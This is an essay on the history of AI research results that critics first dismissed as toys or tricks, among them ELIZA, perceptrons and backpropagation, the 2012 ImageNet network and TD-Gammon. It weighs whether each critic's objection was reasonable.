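# Research milestones first dismissed as toys or tricks, and how they came to be recognised

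## What it means to dismiss a result as a toy or a trick

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of how to make machines do things that require intelligence when people do them. Several results that shaped the field were dismissed at first, from the small neural networks of the 1980s to the mathematical claims of 2026. Critics thought the task was too small or too special, or attributed the success to computing power. Other results were praised at first but led to far less than people had hoped, and anyone who wants to know when to believe a dismissal has to look at those too.

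In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½, and many people saw this as a triumph of AI. John McCarthy, who had coined the field's name four decades earlier, was disappointed that the machine owed its strength to sheer computing power and had little of an expert player's understanding of the game. He also thought that the fixation on winning tournaments had harmed science.

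McCarthy's complaint was about what the victory was worth. He did not dispute the score or predict what later machines would fail to do. People who call a result a toy or a trick often mean both that it is worth little and that it will never work on anything bigger. These complaints should be considered separately, because different evidence bears on each.

### Four objections

A toy problem is a task that researchers have made small or simple enough to study, and whose solution may or may not carry over to tasks of realistic size. Early AI research relied on such tasks. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) lists programs that played checkers and chess, proved theorems in geometry, solved analogy puzzles from IQ tests and recognised letters of the alphabet. By 1961 Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of the field, was already announcing that a new era was about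 to begin.

The **size objection** is the claim that a method works on small problems but will fail or need too much computation on large ones. Game programs that look ahead show why this objection has force. If every position offers *b* moves, looking *d* moves ahead means examining about *b*<sup>*d*</sup> positions. With 10 moves per position, looking six moves ahead means examining a million positions. With 30, roughly the figure for chess, the total is 729 million, and with 250, roughly the figure for the board game go, it is about 244 trillion. Decent checkers play by this method is therefore very little evidence that the method would work for go.

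The **domain objection** is the claim that a method works only because of special features of the task used to demonstrate it. In *ELIZA*, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1966) came close to making this objection to his own program, which held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. He chose the psychiatric interview because a psychiatrist can pose as someone who knows almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, which a customer would not assume of a ticket clerk.

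The **brute-force objection** is the claim that a result comes from computing power and not from a worthwhile idea. Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines* illustrates brute force with a computer that looks for a four-digit number by trying 0000, then 0001, then 0002. It will find the number within 10,000 attempts, but the search won't teach anyone anything.

The **understanding objection** is that a system gives the right outputs without grasping what they mean. When Watson, an IBM program, beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the philosopher John Searle replied that Watson did not know it had won. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same objection to large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce likely next words. She says they manipulate only the form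 of language and calls the result a parlour trick.

The size and domain objections are predictions. Someone can refute the first by making the method work on a large problem with practical resources, and the second by making it work on a task without the special features of the original. Until someone tries, a critic who raises either objection may be reasonable and still turn out to be wrong.

The brute-force objection is a judgement of scientific worth, so a critic can accept every result and still hold it. Later work provides only indirect evidence for or against it, by showing whether the method taught anyone anything or led to something else. But the objection often includes a prediction. "It is only brute force, so it will stop at chess" is a domain objection, which can be tested by trying the method on other problems.

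The objection that a system lacks understanding is harder to assess than the others because it concedes that the outputs are right. Whether any performance could answer it depends on what the critic means by understanding. The 1966 ELIZA paper proposed a test: a system understands if it can draw valid conclusions from what someone tells it, and keeping a conversation going does not count. By that definition, the objection is a forecast that later performance could prove wrong, like the others. On Bender's account, the reader imagines a mind behind the text, so more fluent text would presumably strengthen the illusion without settling whether the system understands. An objection of that sort may well be true, but it doesn't help a forecaster because it is compatible with any level of performance.

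### The AI effect and its opposite

Critics can also change the standard after the fact. The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Weizenbaum described the experience in print in 1966. Once somebody explains a program in plain language, he wrote, the observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves it from the shelf for intelligent things to the shelf for curios. Larry Tesler, in *CV*, a page on his own website, dates his version of the idea to about 1970. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, collected dated versions from 1971 onwards.

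| Date | Wording | Credited to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | "its magic crumbles away" | Weizenbaum | His own paper |
| About 1970 | "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" | Tesler | His own later statement |
| 1971 | "a collective name for problems which we do not yet know how to solve" | Bertram Raphael | Second-hand, through Donald Michie |
| 1979 | "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" | Tesler | Douglas Hofstadter's version, which Tesler corrects |
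| 1979 | "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking" | Pamela McCorduck | Her own words |
| 2011 | "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore" | John McCarthy | Posthumous, through Bertrand Meyer |

Readers probably know the McCarthy line best, but its attribution has the weakest support. O'Toole found nobody who credited McCarthy with it before October 2011, the month he died. Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman all repeat it in their books, and all three cite the same 2012 article. Several similar anonymous versions date from the 1980s, including "If it works, it isn't AI" from 1984, so McCarthy may have said it, or people may have credited a common joke to him because he was famous.

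These sayings also make different claims. Raphael's is about the name of a research field. Once researchers solve a problem, it is no longer called AI and becomes part of another field. Symbolic mathematics by computer (factorising polynomials, integrating, differentiating) began as an AI problem and, as O'Toole recounts, became part of the study of algorithms, but nobody thought less of the work for it. Tesler's saying is about intelligence itself, and only the reasoning it describes takes credit away from a result. Many people, he explains, define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

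The complaint about the label is now out of date. Bender points out, with some irritation, that by 2025 people were applying the term AI to transcription software, recommendation systems, face matching and much else that works, which she attributes to marketing.

The AI effect, which experimenters have since looked for in ordinary people, is not always unfair. Joseph Weizenbaum wanted his own program, ELIZA, to be demoted. He wrote that his paper was meant to bring about this re-evaluation and that "few programs ever needed it more."

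The way ELIZA worked bears him out. The program scanned a typed sentence for keywords and kept the highest-ranking one. Each keyword came with patterns for cutting up a sentence and templates for building a reply. For example, the pattern (0 YOU 0 ME), in which 0 stands for any number of words, cuts "It seems that you hate me" into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The template (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) then inserts the third part to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The program would have treated any other verb the same way. If it found no keyword, it gave an empty remark or reused something from earlier in the conversation.

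People who used ELIZA nevertheless felt that it understood them. Bender retells the two stories that shocked the program's author. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that he would not see her private conversation with it, and professional psychologists talked excitedly about using it to widen access to therapy. The tendency to credit a computer program with understanding because it produces fluent language is called the ELIZA effect. It is the opposite error to the AI effect, and ELIZA prompted both. Neither reaction was based on measuring what the program could do. The enthusiasts judged it by the surface of the conversation, while a programmer who dismisses it because its rules are simple is judging by the mechanism, even though simple rules can sometimes achieve a lot.

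ELIZA also shows how quickly people forget what a result was for. It is remembered as the first chatbot and a caricature of a therapist. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) uses a recently discovered manuscript and other evidence to argue that Joseph Weizenbaum meant it as a platform for research on communication between people and machines.

### Learning machines and how researchers test them

ELIZA followed hand-written rules. Most disputed results since then have come from programs that learn, and a few terms describe nearly all of them.

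A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by the strength of its connection (the weight), adds up the products and passes on a number that depends on the sum. With two inputs *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, the output is *f*(*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>), where *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> are the weights and *f* is a fixed rule, such as "pass on the sum if it is positive, otherwise pass on zero". To train the network, researchers repeatedly run it on examples (the training data), measure how far its answers are from the right ones, and use an algorithm to change the weights slightly to reduce the error. Backpropagation is a way of computing how each weight in a many-layered network should change.

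Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward, without a list of right answers. The system acts and receives a reward, such as a point for winning a game, often long after the actions that earned it. Training makes the actions that tend to lead to reward more likely. In self-play, the system learns a game by playing against itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate and it never runs out of practice. Self-play requires a task that has firm rules and a clear outcome, and that a computer can replay millions of times. Board games meet these requirements but most real-world tasks don't, so critics of self-play often raise the domain objection.

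Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A system might simply memorise its training examples, so researchers usually test it on held-out data, examples that the developers kept out of training. A system that succeeds on these generalises in one sense. Bender distinguishes two further senses. An algorithm may be general because researchers can train it afresh for many tasks, although each trained system remains a specialist. Some researchers also want a system that learns as flexibly as a person does, an ambition she regards as far more problematic. The distinction matters for the domain objection. If a method wins at backgammon and, after fresh training, at go, then critics were wrong if they said that the method suited only backgammon, but right if they said only that the backgammon program could do nothing else.

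### Three dates and a missing denominator

Each case has three dates: the date of the result, the date of the deciding test (the later result that settled, for most researchers, whether an objection was right), and the date by which most of the field had accepted the original result. The recognition lag runs from the first date to the third. The second date is included to be fair to the critics. Suppose a method appears in one year, passes a large-scale test twenty years later, and is generally accepted two years after that. The lag is twenty-two years, but for the first twenty the critics were waiting for evidence that did not exist, so only the last two look like stubbornness.

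A result usually has a publication date, but when it was accepted is a matter of judgement, inferred from what researchers adopt, cite and fund. There may be no test that could settle the understanding objection, and often none for the brute-force objection. It also matters that critics' words come from sources of the time, because quotations can become unreliable over a few decades, as the McCarthy saying shows.

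The choice of cases is a bigger problem. People remember a dismissed result if it later triumphed, and they remember the critic because he was wrong. Most failed toys are forgotten, and the people who doubted them get no credit. In 1964 Daniel Bobrow wrote STUDENT, a program that solved school algebra problems stated in English. Specialists admired it, but few people outside the history of computing have heard of it. Two official reports, the American ALPAC report of 1966 and the British Lighthill report of 1973, found great enthusiasm but poor results in AI research, as Bender recounts, and both countries then cut funding. Few people now talk about the sceptics who had predicted this.

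A list of vindicated results therefore proves little by itself, however long it is. Six vindicated results would be impressive if critics had dismissed eight in all, but would mean almost nothing if they had dismissed six hundred, and nobody has kept count. It helps to also consider well-known disappointments, such as SHRDLU (a program from around 1970 that discussed toy blocks in English), Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s, and Watson. But each of these drew enough praise at the start for people to notice when it fell short, whereas a small result that critics dismissed and that then went nowhere has usually left no trace beyond a conference paper.

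## Neural networks trained by backpropagation: toy-sized problems, 1986 to 2012

Critics have objected at least twice that neural networks' success on small problems might not carry over to large ones, and the mathematician Seymour Papert was among them both times. In 1969 he and Marvin Minsky raised the objection against the perceptron, a learning machine that the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had described in 1958. In 1988 Papert raised it against backpropagation, which can train networks that the perceptron's learning rule cannot. Most computer vision researchers did not consider the second objection answered until after a photograph-recognition contest in 2012.

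### The perceptron and its limits

A perceptron answers a yes-or-no question about a picture. Each of its detectors takes some points of the picture as input and outputs 1 or 0. The perceptron answers yes if the weighted sum of these outputs is above a threshold, *θ*. Rosenblatt's group mostly studied machines with randomly chosen detectors, so learning meant changing the weights and the threshold. If the machine wrongly answers no, the learning rule raises the weights of the detectors that output 1, and if it wrongly answers yes, the rule lowers them. A theorem guarantees that this procedure will eventually find correct weights if any exist.

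People could teach a perceptron without programming it, and it looked a little like a brain. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) estimated that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with the idea. They complained that enthusiasts had publicised it as a general-purpose learning machine in books, articles and reports that mostly had no scientific value. They were hostile critics, but they had a point about the convergence theorem, which guarantees that a perceptron will eventually find correct weights if any exist. Trying every possible setting would also find them eventually, so the learning speed is what matters, and for some tasks no correct weights exist.

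The smallest such task is the exclusive-or. There are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the right answer is yes if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose the machine answers yes when *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> > *θ*. The four possible cases then impose four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 (no): 0 ≤ *θ*
- Inputs 1 and 0 (yes): *w*<sub>1</sub> > *θ*
- Inputs 0 and 1 (yes): *w*<sub>2</sub> > *θ*
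- Inputs 1 and 1 (no): *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> ≤ *θ*

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> > 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least *θ*, so the sum of the weights exceeds *θ*, which contradicts the last condition. If either input alone is enough to make the machine answer yes, both together must also make it answer yes.

Adding one hidden unit between the inputs and the output solves the exclusive-or problem, in which the output should be on only when exactly one of two inputs is on. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) describes such a network. The hidden unit receives both inputs with weights of +1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are on. The output unit receives both inputs with weights of +1 and the hidden unit with a weight of −2, and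 its threshold is 0.5. Its total is 1 when one input is on, so it comes on, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are on, so it stays off.

The contradiction behind the exclusive-or problem also arises in pictures. Minsky and Papert proved that no perceptron whose detectors each cover only a small patch can tell whether a figure is all in one piece. Take, for example, a figure made of three long horizontal bars, one above the other, with the middle bar joined at each end to either the top bar or the bottom bar. If both joins go to the same bar, the remaining bar is loose and the figure is in two pieces. The figure is therefore connected only when exactly one join goes down, which is the exclusive-or. No detector covers both ends, so the two joins contribute to the perceptron's total separately. If both joins start at the top and moving either one down takes the total past the threshold, moving both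 down takes it further still, and the perceptron wrongly classifies a figure in two pieces as connected.

Larger detectors help, but Minsky and Papert found that a perceptron needs detectors that each look at many hundreds of points to recognise connectedness on a grid of 100 by 100 points. For some other tasks, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest grows faster than exponentially with the number of points. They warned that no good could come of experiments that ignored limits which would appear "as soon as the small model is scaled up to a usable size". They based this size objection on proofs for particular tasks. They also proved that some tasks that look hard are easy. For example, a perceptron can tell whether a figure is convex with detectors that each look at only three points.

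### Why the first wave of research declined

The book probably contributed to the decline of neural networks, as the popular story has it, but the research was already in trouble. According to *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, a Lehigh University library exhibition page, the book's criticisms had a huge impact on AI research and made neural networks unpopular for a time. But in their introduction, Minsky and Papert called the results of hundreds of earlier projects generally disappointing. The machines usually did well on very simple problems, got rapidly worse as the tasks became harder, and did not improve much when researchers made them bigger or ran them for longer. That summary calls for some caution because critics wrote it, but a sociological history, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), also dates the closing of the controversy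 to the late 1960s and devotes a section to the crisis of the early networks.

Minsky and Papert's theorems were narrower than their reputation suggested, because they covered only machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could overcome the limits, and Rumelhart and colleagues credit them with pointing out that a network with enough suitable hidden units can produce any required output for any input. Researchers still lacked a dependable way to train the hidden units.

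Papert later admitted to some hostility in the work. He and Minsky had thought researchers were wasting money and effort on misleading practical applications of neural networks. But he denied that they had set out to kill the field, and said that more than half the book was about surprising things perceptrons could do. In his view, AI researchers wanted a single verdict on each kind of machine, so they took the book's analysis of which tasks suited perceptrons as proof that neural networks were bad at everything.

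### How backpropagation works

Training hidden units is difficult because nobody knows in advance what they should do. The training data contain the right answer for each output unit, but a hidden unit has no right answer of its own. It only affects the units that come after it. Backpropagation uses those effects to work out how each weight should change:

1. Feed an example into the network and compute the output of every unit, layer by layer. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called its bias, which does the job of a threshold. If the total is *s*, the unit's output is *o* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>), a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1.
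2. For each output unit, compare the output *o* with the target *t* and compute an error signal, *δ* = (*t* − *o*) × *o*(1 − *o*). The factor *o*(1 − *o*) is the slope of the curve at that point, so it measures how much a small change in the total would change the output.
3. For each hidden unit, take the error signal of every unit that it feeds, multiply it by the weight of the connection, and add up the results. Multiply the sum by the hidden unit's own slope, *o*(1 − *o*), to get its error signal. If there are more hidden layers, repeat this for each of them, working backwards.
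4. Change each weight by *η* × *δ* × *o*, where *δ* is the error signal of the receiving unit, *o* is the output of the sending unit, and *η* is a small number called the learning rate.

Suppose both inputs of an exclusive-or network are 1, so the target is low, say 0.1, but the output is 0.7. The output unit's error signal is (0.1 − 0.7) × 0.7 × 0.3 = −0.126. If a hidden unit has an output of 0.6 and a weight of −2 to the output unit, its error signal is 0.6 × 0.4 × (−0.126 × −2), or about +0.06. This signal is positive, so the weights from the inputs to the hidden unit increase. The hidden unit becomes more active, which lowers the output toward the target. With a learning rate of 0.5, each of those weights rises by 0.03 before the network moves on to the next example.

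The curve must be smooth because the perceptron's sharp threshold has no usable slope. The weights must also start at small random values. If they all started equal, hidden units with the same connections would receive identical error signals and would always do the same job.

The method is also efficient, because the backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass. A cruder approach would change one weight slightly at a time and rerun the network to see whether the error fell, but a network with a million weights would then need a million extra runs for each round of changes.

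Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus, and several people found it independently. Paul Werbos had described it in 1974, and Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledge that David Parker and Yann LeCun had published similar methods in 1985. Their own report became a chapter of the book *Parallel Distributed Processing* in 1986, and a short account, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), appeared in *Nature* the same year. These two publications were far more influential than the earlier ones, so 1986 is the sensible date for the result.

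### The exclusive-or experiment

Rumelhart and colleagues tested the method on exclusive-or because a network without hidden units cannot solve it. In the run they describe in most detail, a network with one hidden unit found a solution after 558 sweeps through the four cases, or 2,232 presentations. The trained network had weights of −6.4 from each input to the hidden unit, −4.2 from each input to the output unit, and −9.4 from the hidden unit to the output unit. The biases were 2.2 for the hidden unit and 6.3 for the output unit. The last column shows the outputs calculated from these values with the formula for *o*, beside those of the network with weights set by hand.

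| Inputs | Right answer | Set by hand: hidden unit, output | Trained: hidden unit, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.90, 0.10 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.01, 0.88 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.01, 0.88 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0.00, 0.11 |

The trained outputs stop short of 0 and 1 because the curve never reaches either, so the researchers typically used 0.1 and 0.9 as targets. Training produced roughly the reverse of the hand-built solution. The trained network's hidden unit comes on when both inputs are off, whereas the hand-built network's comes on when both are on.

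Many people had expected this kind of training to get stuck at a local minimum, a setting of the weights that every small change makes worse, even though a better setting exists elsewhere. The researchers ran the exclusive-or problem hundreds of times, and training got stuck only twice. In one of those runs, the network still gave an output of 0.5 for two of the four cases after 6,587 presentations of each case. The researchers found only one other local minimum in many hundreds of runs on various problems.

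The other problems were small too. One network had to pass eight patterns through three hidden units and reproduce them as output. In training it developed something close to a binary code, which nobody had programmed in. Another task was parity, in which the right answer is yes if an odd number of inputs are on. The exclusive-or is parity with two inputs, and the team tried versions with up to eight. A network with four inputs needed 2,825 presentations of each of its 16 patterns, or 45,200 in total, about twenty times as many as the exclusive-or had taken. The comparison is rough, because these were single runs of differently wired networks, but a twentyfold increase from doubling the number of inputs was not a good sign for larger problems.

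One result, however, hinted that larger networks were not harder to train. Yves Chauvin, a student in the laboratory, found that raising the number of hidden units from two to 32 cut the average number of presentations needed to learn the exclusive-or from about 245 to about 120, though each presentation to a larger network takes more computation.

In the exclusive-or, parity and coding tests that the team described in detail, training covered every possible case. The results therefore showed that the method could find working weights, but not whether the network would generalise to new cases, as it would need to for recognising speech or photographs.

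### Papert's objection

When Papert published *One AI or Many?* in 1988, neural networks had become fashionable under the name connectionism. He gave the name Exor to a network that had learned exclusive-or, and asked whether people should be more impressed that it learned at all or that it took 2,232 repetitions.

He did not think its size was enough to condemn it. He found it hard to respect critics of the Wright brothers who had complained that "a short hop on a beach" did not prove that useful air transport was feasible. People have to judge a first step before they know whether the project will succeed. He thought this was harder in AI, where "a little intelligence is counted as stupidity," than in aviation, where a short flight is still a flight.

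Papert wanted a theory of which tasks a neural network could learn quickly, which it would learn slowly, and why one network had taken 2,232 repetitions. The connectionists had no such theory. In a new chapter for a reissue of *Perceptrons*, he and Minsky had suggested that the whole revival might rest on quicksand, because all the evidence came from "toy-sized problems" and nobody had offered an analysis to show that performance would hold up at realistic sizes.

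This argument was serious because many methods that are useless in practice can solve a problem with four cases, so success on one is weak evidence that a method is useful. The perceptron's history also counted against the new networks, because this closely related machine had done well on simple problems but badly on harder ones, even with more computing time.

Papert also argued that storing everything a network learns across the same set of weights, an idea connectionists liked, makes it harder for the network to learn several things at once. A network can easily learn to respond to "one, zero" or to "zero, one", but learning both is harder. *Perceptrons* contains a proof that the added difficulty of such combinations can be arbitrarily large. If a picture is divided into three equal regions, A, B and C, a perceptron can determine whether A contains more black points than C using detectors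 that cover one point each, and it can do the same for B and C. But to determine whether both statements are true at once, it needs detectors that cover more and more points as the picture grows.

Papert then asked who had the burden of proof. A network with hidden units is not quite a perceptron, so the theorems do not apply to it directly. The connectionists assumed that their networks were free of the problem until someone proved otherwise. Papert thought they should treat the problem as possible until someone ruled it out, especially as Exor already showed mild signs of it.

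He also denied that faster computers had revived the field, pointing out that the influential demonstrations all ran on small machines and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He attributed the revival to cultural trends, including the glamour of supercomputers and of biology.

Papert's argument is weaker where he goes beyond asking for evidence and states flatly that networks, like brute-force search programs, "scale very badly". His theorems showed this for perceptrons on particular tasks, but he had no comparable result for networks trained by backpropagation. Nobody had shown that these networks would scale, but his claim that they would not was a prediction based on an analogy with the older perceptron.

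### Success with digits, and little interest

Researchers working on backpropagation knew that scaling was a problem. In the 1980s some were already reporting preliminary results on scaling and discussing the difficulties they expected with realistic speech recognition. Progress over the next two decades was mixed.

The best results came from convolutional networks, which LeCun and his colleagues trained by backpropagation. A convolutional network slides the same small detector over the whole image, so if it learns to find an edge in one corner, it can find one anywhere. Reusing the detector also greatly reduces the number of weights. In 1990 LeCun's group published a convolutional network that read real handwritten digits, and banks later used similar networks to read cheques.

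Good results on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR, a collection of tiny photographs, did not persuade computer vision researchers, who regarded both as toy datasets. A digit is a simple shape on a plain background and belongs to one of ten classes, while objects in ordinary photographs vary in position, lighting and surroundings. By 2012 the best systems had an error rate below 0.3% on MNIST, close to human performance, but researchers could infer little from this about how well the systems would recognise a leopard in a photograph of long grass.

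Networks with many layers, which should have been the most powerful, were also hard to train. Part of the reason is that the slope *o*(1 − *o*) in the formula for the error signal is never more than 0.25, so each layer cuts the signal to a quarter or less unless the weights make up for it. Over seven layers, the signal can shrink by a factor of more than 16,000. Many researchers concluded that deep networks were too difficult to train from random starting weights.

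Interest in neural networks faded in the 1990s and 2000s. Researchers joked that having "neural networks" in the title hurt a paper's chances at NIPS, the Neural Information Processing Systems conference. In computer vision, most researchers preferred to design image features by hand, using what they knew about the task, and leave only the final classification to a learning algorithm.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who eventually overcame the resistance, give the clearest example of it in a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). They recall that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators in about 2012 on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They had a stake in the dispute, but if their account is right, the reviewers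 doubted whether anyone could learn something from a system that had worked out its own features, and did not claim that the system failed. Their complaint was therefore closer to the brute-force objection. Many in the field at the time also predicted that no network would ever learn to classify objects in natural images from labelled examples alone.

Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher, was one of the sceptics, but he told Geoffrey Hinton that good results on the real-world datasets his colleagues used would change their minds. The demand was fair and unusually useful, since it gave Hinton a test to aim at.

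### ImageNet

ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million labelled photographs assembled by Fei-Fei Li's group, made the test possible. Earlier collections typically held tens of thousands. The annual ImageNet contest used about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Entrants could submit five guesses for each test image, and the top-5 error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

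Krizhevsky and colleagues entered a network with 60 million adjustable values and eight layers of weights, five of them convolutional. They trained it by backpropagation on two gaming graphics cards for five or six days. In that time it went through the training set about 90 times, for a total of roughly 108 million presentations, compared with 2,232 for Exor.

Several of their choices dealt with problems that had held back earlier networks. Each unit passed on its total if it was positive and zero otherwise, instead of using an S-shaped curve, so the slope was 1 for any positive total. In one comparison, a network with this rule reached a given accuracy six times faster than an equivalent network with an S-shaped curve. To stop the network from memorising its training images, they cropped and mirrored the images at random and, in two layers, switched off a random half of the units each time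 an image was shown.

They won with a top-5 error rate of 15.3%, and the runner-up had 26.2%. They averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on the full ImageNet collection. A single network trained only on the contest images had an error rate of 18.2%, which would still have beaten the runner-up by eight percentage points, even though the runner-up had also averaged several classifiers, which used hand-designed features. Depth also mattered, since removing any one of the middle layers made the network's first guess wrong on about 2% more of the images.

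When the team presented the results at a workshop that autumn, everyone was impressed, but the vision researchers had doubts. They asked whether a network that could name the main object in a photograph would help with other tasks, such as finding every object in a scene. They also wondered whether other groups could reproduce such delicate engineering, and what guaranteed that training would not end in a poor local minimum.

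Sceptics and believers both ran experiments to find out. Ross Girshick and his colleagues built R-CNN, which uses an ordinary vision algorithm to propose regions of an image that might contain an object, then analyses each region with a modified version of the ImageNet network. R-CNN had the best object detection results to date on PASCAL VOC, a standard dataset. PASCAL VOC was too small to train a large network from scratch, so the results showed that something the network had learned from ImageNet carried over to a different task.

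Other groups, including students and company researchers, got the training to work reliably in many settings. Within a year or two, most of the field had switched to deep networks. By 2015, according to Krizhevsky and colleagues, better hardware, more layers and other improvements had cut the error rate by a further factor of three.

### Was the objection reasonable?

If it took until 2014 for most vision researchers to accept neural networks, the recognition lag was 28 years. For the first 26 of those years, nobody had shown that the method worked on a large and varied collection of photographs. Researchers could not have shown it much earlier, because the labelled images did not exist and the computation would have cost too much. The sceptics changed their minds quickly once they saw the evidence.

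On the evidence available in 1988, Papert was right to say that the case for neural networks was unproven. The demonstrations were tiny, the parity results suggested that the computation needed might rise steeply for larger problems, and nobody had a theory that showed otherwise. The following years seemed to support his view. Krizhevsky and colleagues themselves say that backpropagation did not meet its advocates' high expectations in the 1980s, because deep networks "needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation."

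He and Minsky had also argued in 1969 that a machine cannot learn much at a reasonable speed unless it starts with some suitable structure, and they were partly right. The ImageNet network had such structure, since its convolutional layers were built on the assumptions that nearby points in an image are related and that a detector useful in one place will be useful in another. Krizhevsky and colleagues say that even ImageNet was too small for a network to learn from without built-in knowledge of this kind. But the network learned the detectors themselves from examples, which most vision researchers had thought it could not do.

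Papert was wrong to treat the computation needed for scaling as a fixed barrier. Training did grow from 2,232 presentations to 108 million, but computing became so much cheaper that two graphics cards could do the work in a week. He thought the powerful new computers mattered to connectionism mainly as a myth, because the demonstrations of the 1980s had not needed them. He was right about those demonstrations, but he did not consider what the same method might do with much more computing power. He also relied heavily on tasks such as connectedness, which he and Minsky had chosen for what they revealed about the machine's limits, and recognising a leopard turned out to be a different sort of problem. He wrongly predicted that connectionism would matter less for its ideas than for drawing attention to the problems it avoided.

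No one ever produced the analysis Papert had asked for. By 2017, Google, Facebook and many other companies were using deep networks, but researchers still had no convincing proof that training would reliably avoid bad local minima. They had accepted the method because it kept working on problems they cared about. Papert's doubts were reasonable until someone had tried it on such problems, but researchers who waited for a theorem would have missed the whole development.

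## TD-Gammon: a learning method thought to work only for backgammon

TD-Gammon was a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. Gerald Tesauro developed it at IBM in the early 1990s, and by 1995 it played about as well as the world's best human players. But attempts to repeat its success in chess and Go were disappointing, and many researchers came to believe that the method worked only because backgammon is an unusual game.

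In backgammon, two players roll dice and move their pieces in opposite directions along a track. The first to take all fifteen pieces off the board wins. A player can hit a lone enemy piece, which sends it back to the far end of the board, or form a wall that blocks enemy pieces. There are 21 possible dice rolls, each with about 20 legal moves, so a program must consider about 400 possibilities per turn, far more than in chess. It cannot search many moves ahead, so it must judge positions well.

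### How temporal-difference learning works

The network receives a description of the board and estimates White's chance of winning. The program tries every legal move and picks the one that leads to the best estimate for its side.

It is hard to work out which moves deserve credit for a win. A game between competent players lasts 50 to 60 moves, and a player who does everything right may still lose to a bad roll. Temporal-difference learning deals with this by correcting each estimate of the chance of winning towards the next one. If the network gives White a 50% chance and then, one move later, a 60% chance, the first estimate was probably a little low. Arthur Samuel used a version of the idea in a checkers program in 1959, and Richard Sutton published the general algorithm, TD(λ), in 1988.

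After each move, the algorithm changes every weight *w* by

*α* × (*Y*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *Y*<sub>*t*</sub>) × (*g*<sub>*t*</sub> + *λg*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *λ*<sup>2</sup>*g*<sub>*t*−2</sub> + …)

Here *Y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the estimate for position *t*, and *α* is the learning rate. The slope *g*<sub>*t*</sub>, which backpropagation computes, is the rate at which *Y*<sub>*t*</sub> rises as the weight increases. The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the correction also applies to earlier positions. Only the latest estimate changes if *λ* is 0, while all the earlier ones count in full if it is 1.

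Suppose the estimate is 0.50 for the second position of a game and 0.60 for the third. For one weight, the slope is 0.2 at the first position and 0.3 at the second. With *α* = 0.1 and *λ* = 0.7, the values Tesauro used, the weighted sum of the slopes is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. The weight therefore rises by 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.44 = 0.0044, which slightly raises the estimates for the first two positions.

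When the game ends, the actual result (1 if White won, 0 if Black won) replaces the next estimate. This result is the only training signal that comes from outside the network. Over many games, the information spreads from final positions back to earlier ones.

There were good reasons to doubt that this would work. The method improves an estimate only if the next estimate is more accurate, and at the start both are nonsense. Tesauro (1992) pointed out in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* that the existing proofs covered only networks without hidden units, and warned that training time might grow exponentially with the length of the game.

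### Tesauro's experiments

Tesauro started with simple endgames and then trained networks on the whole game. He gave them the rules, the number of pieces at each location and whose turn it was, but no advice on strategy. The initial weights were random, so the first games were absurd and could last for thousands of moves. He had expected the experiment to provide only a baseline for more sensible approaches.

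The best network had 40 hidden units and played 200,000 games against itself over two weeks on a workstation. It won 66.2% of 10,000 games against Gammontool, a typical commercial program, while untrained networks won about 1%. An identical network trained on more than 15,000 positions labelled by a human expert won only 59.4%. The self-taught network also matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had won the backgammon championship at the 1989 Computer Olympiad using hand-designed features such as measures of blockade strength. One hidden unit in the self-taught network had come to respond to the lead in the race, and another to the chances of an attack.

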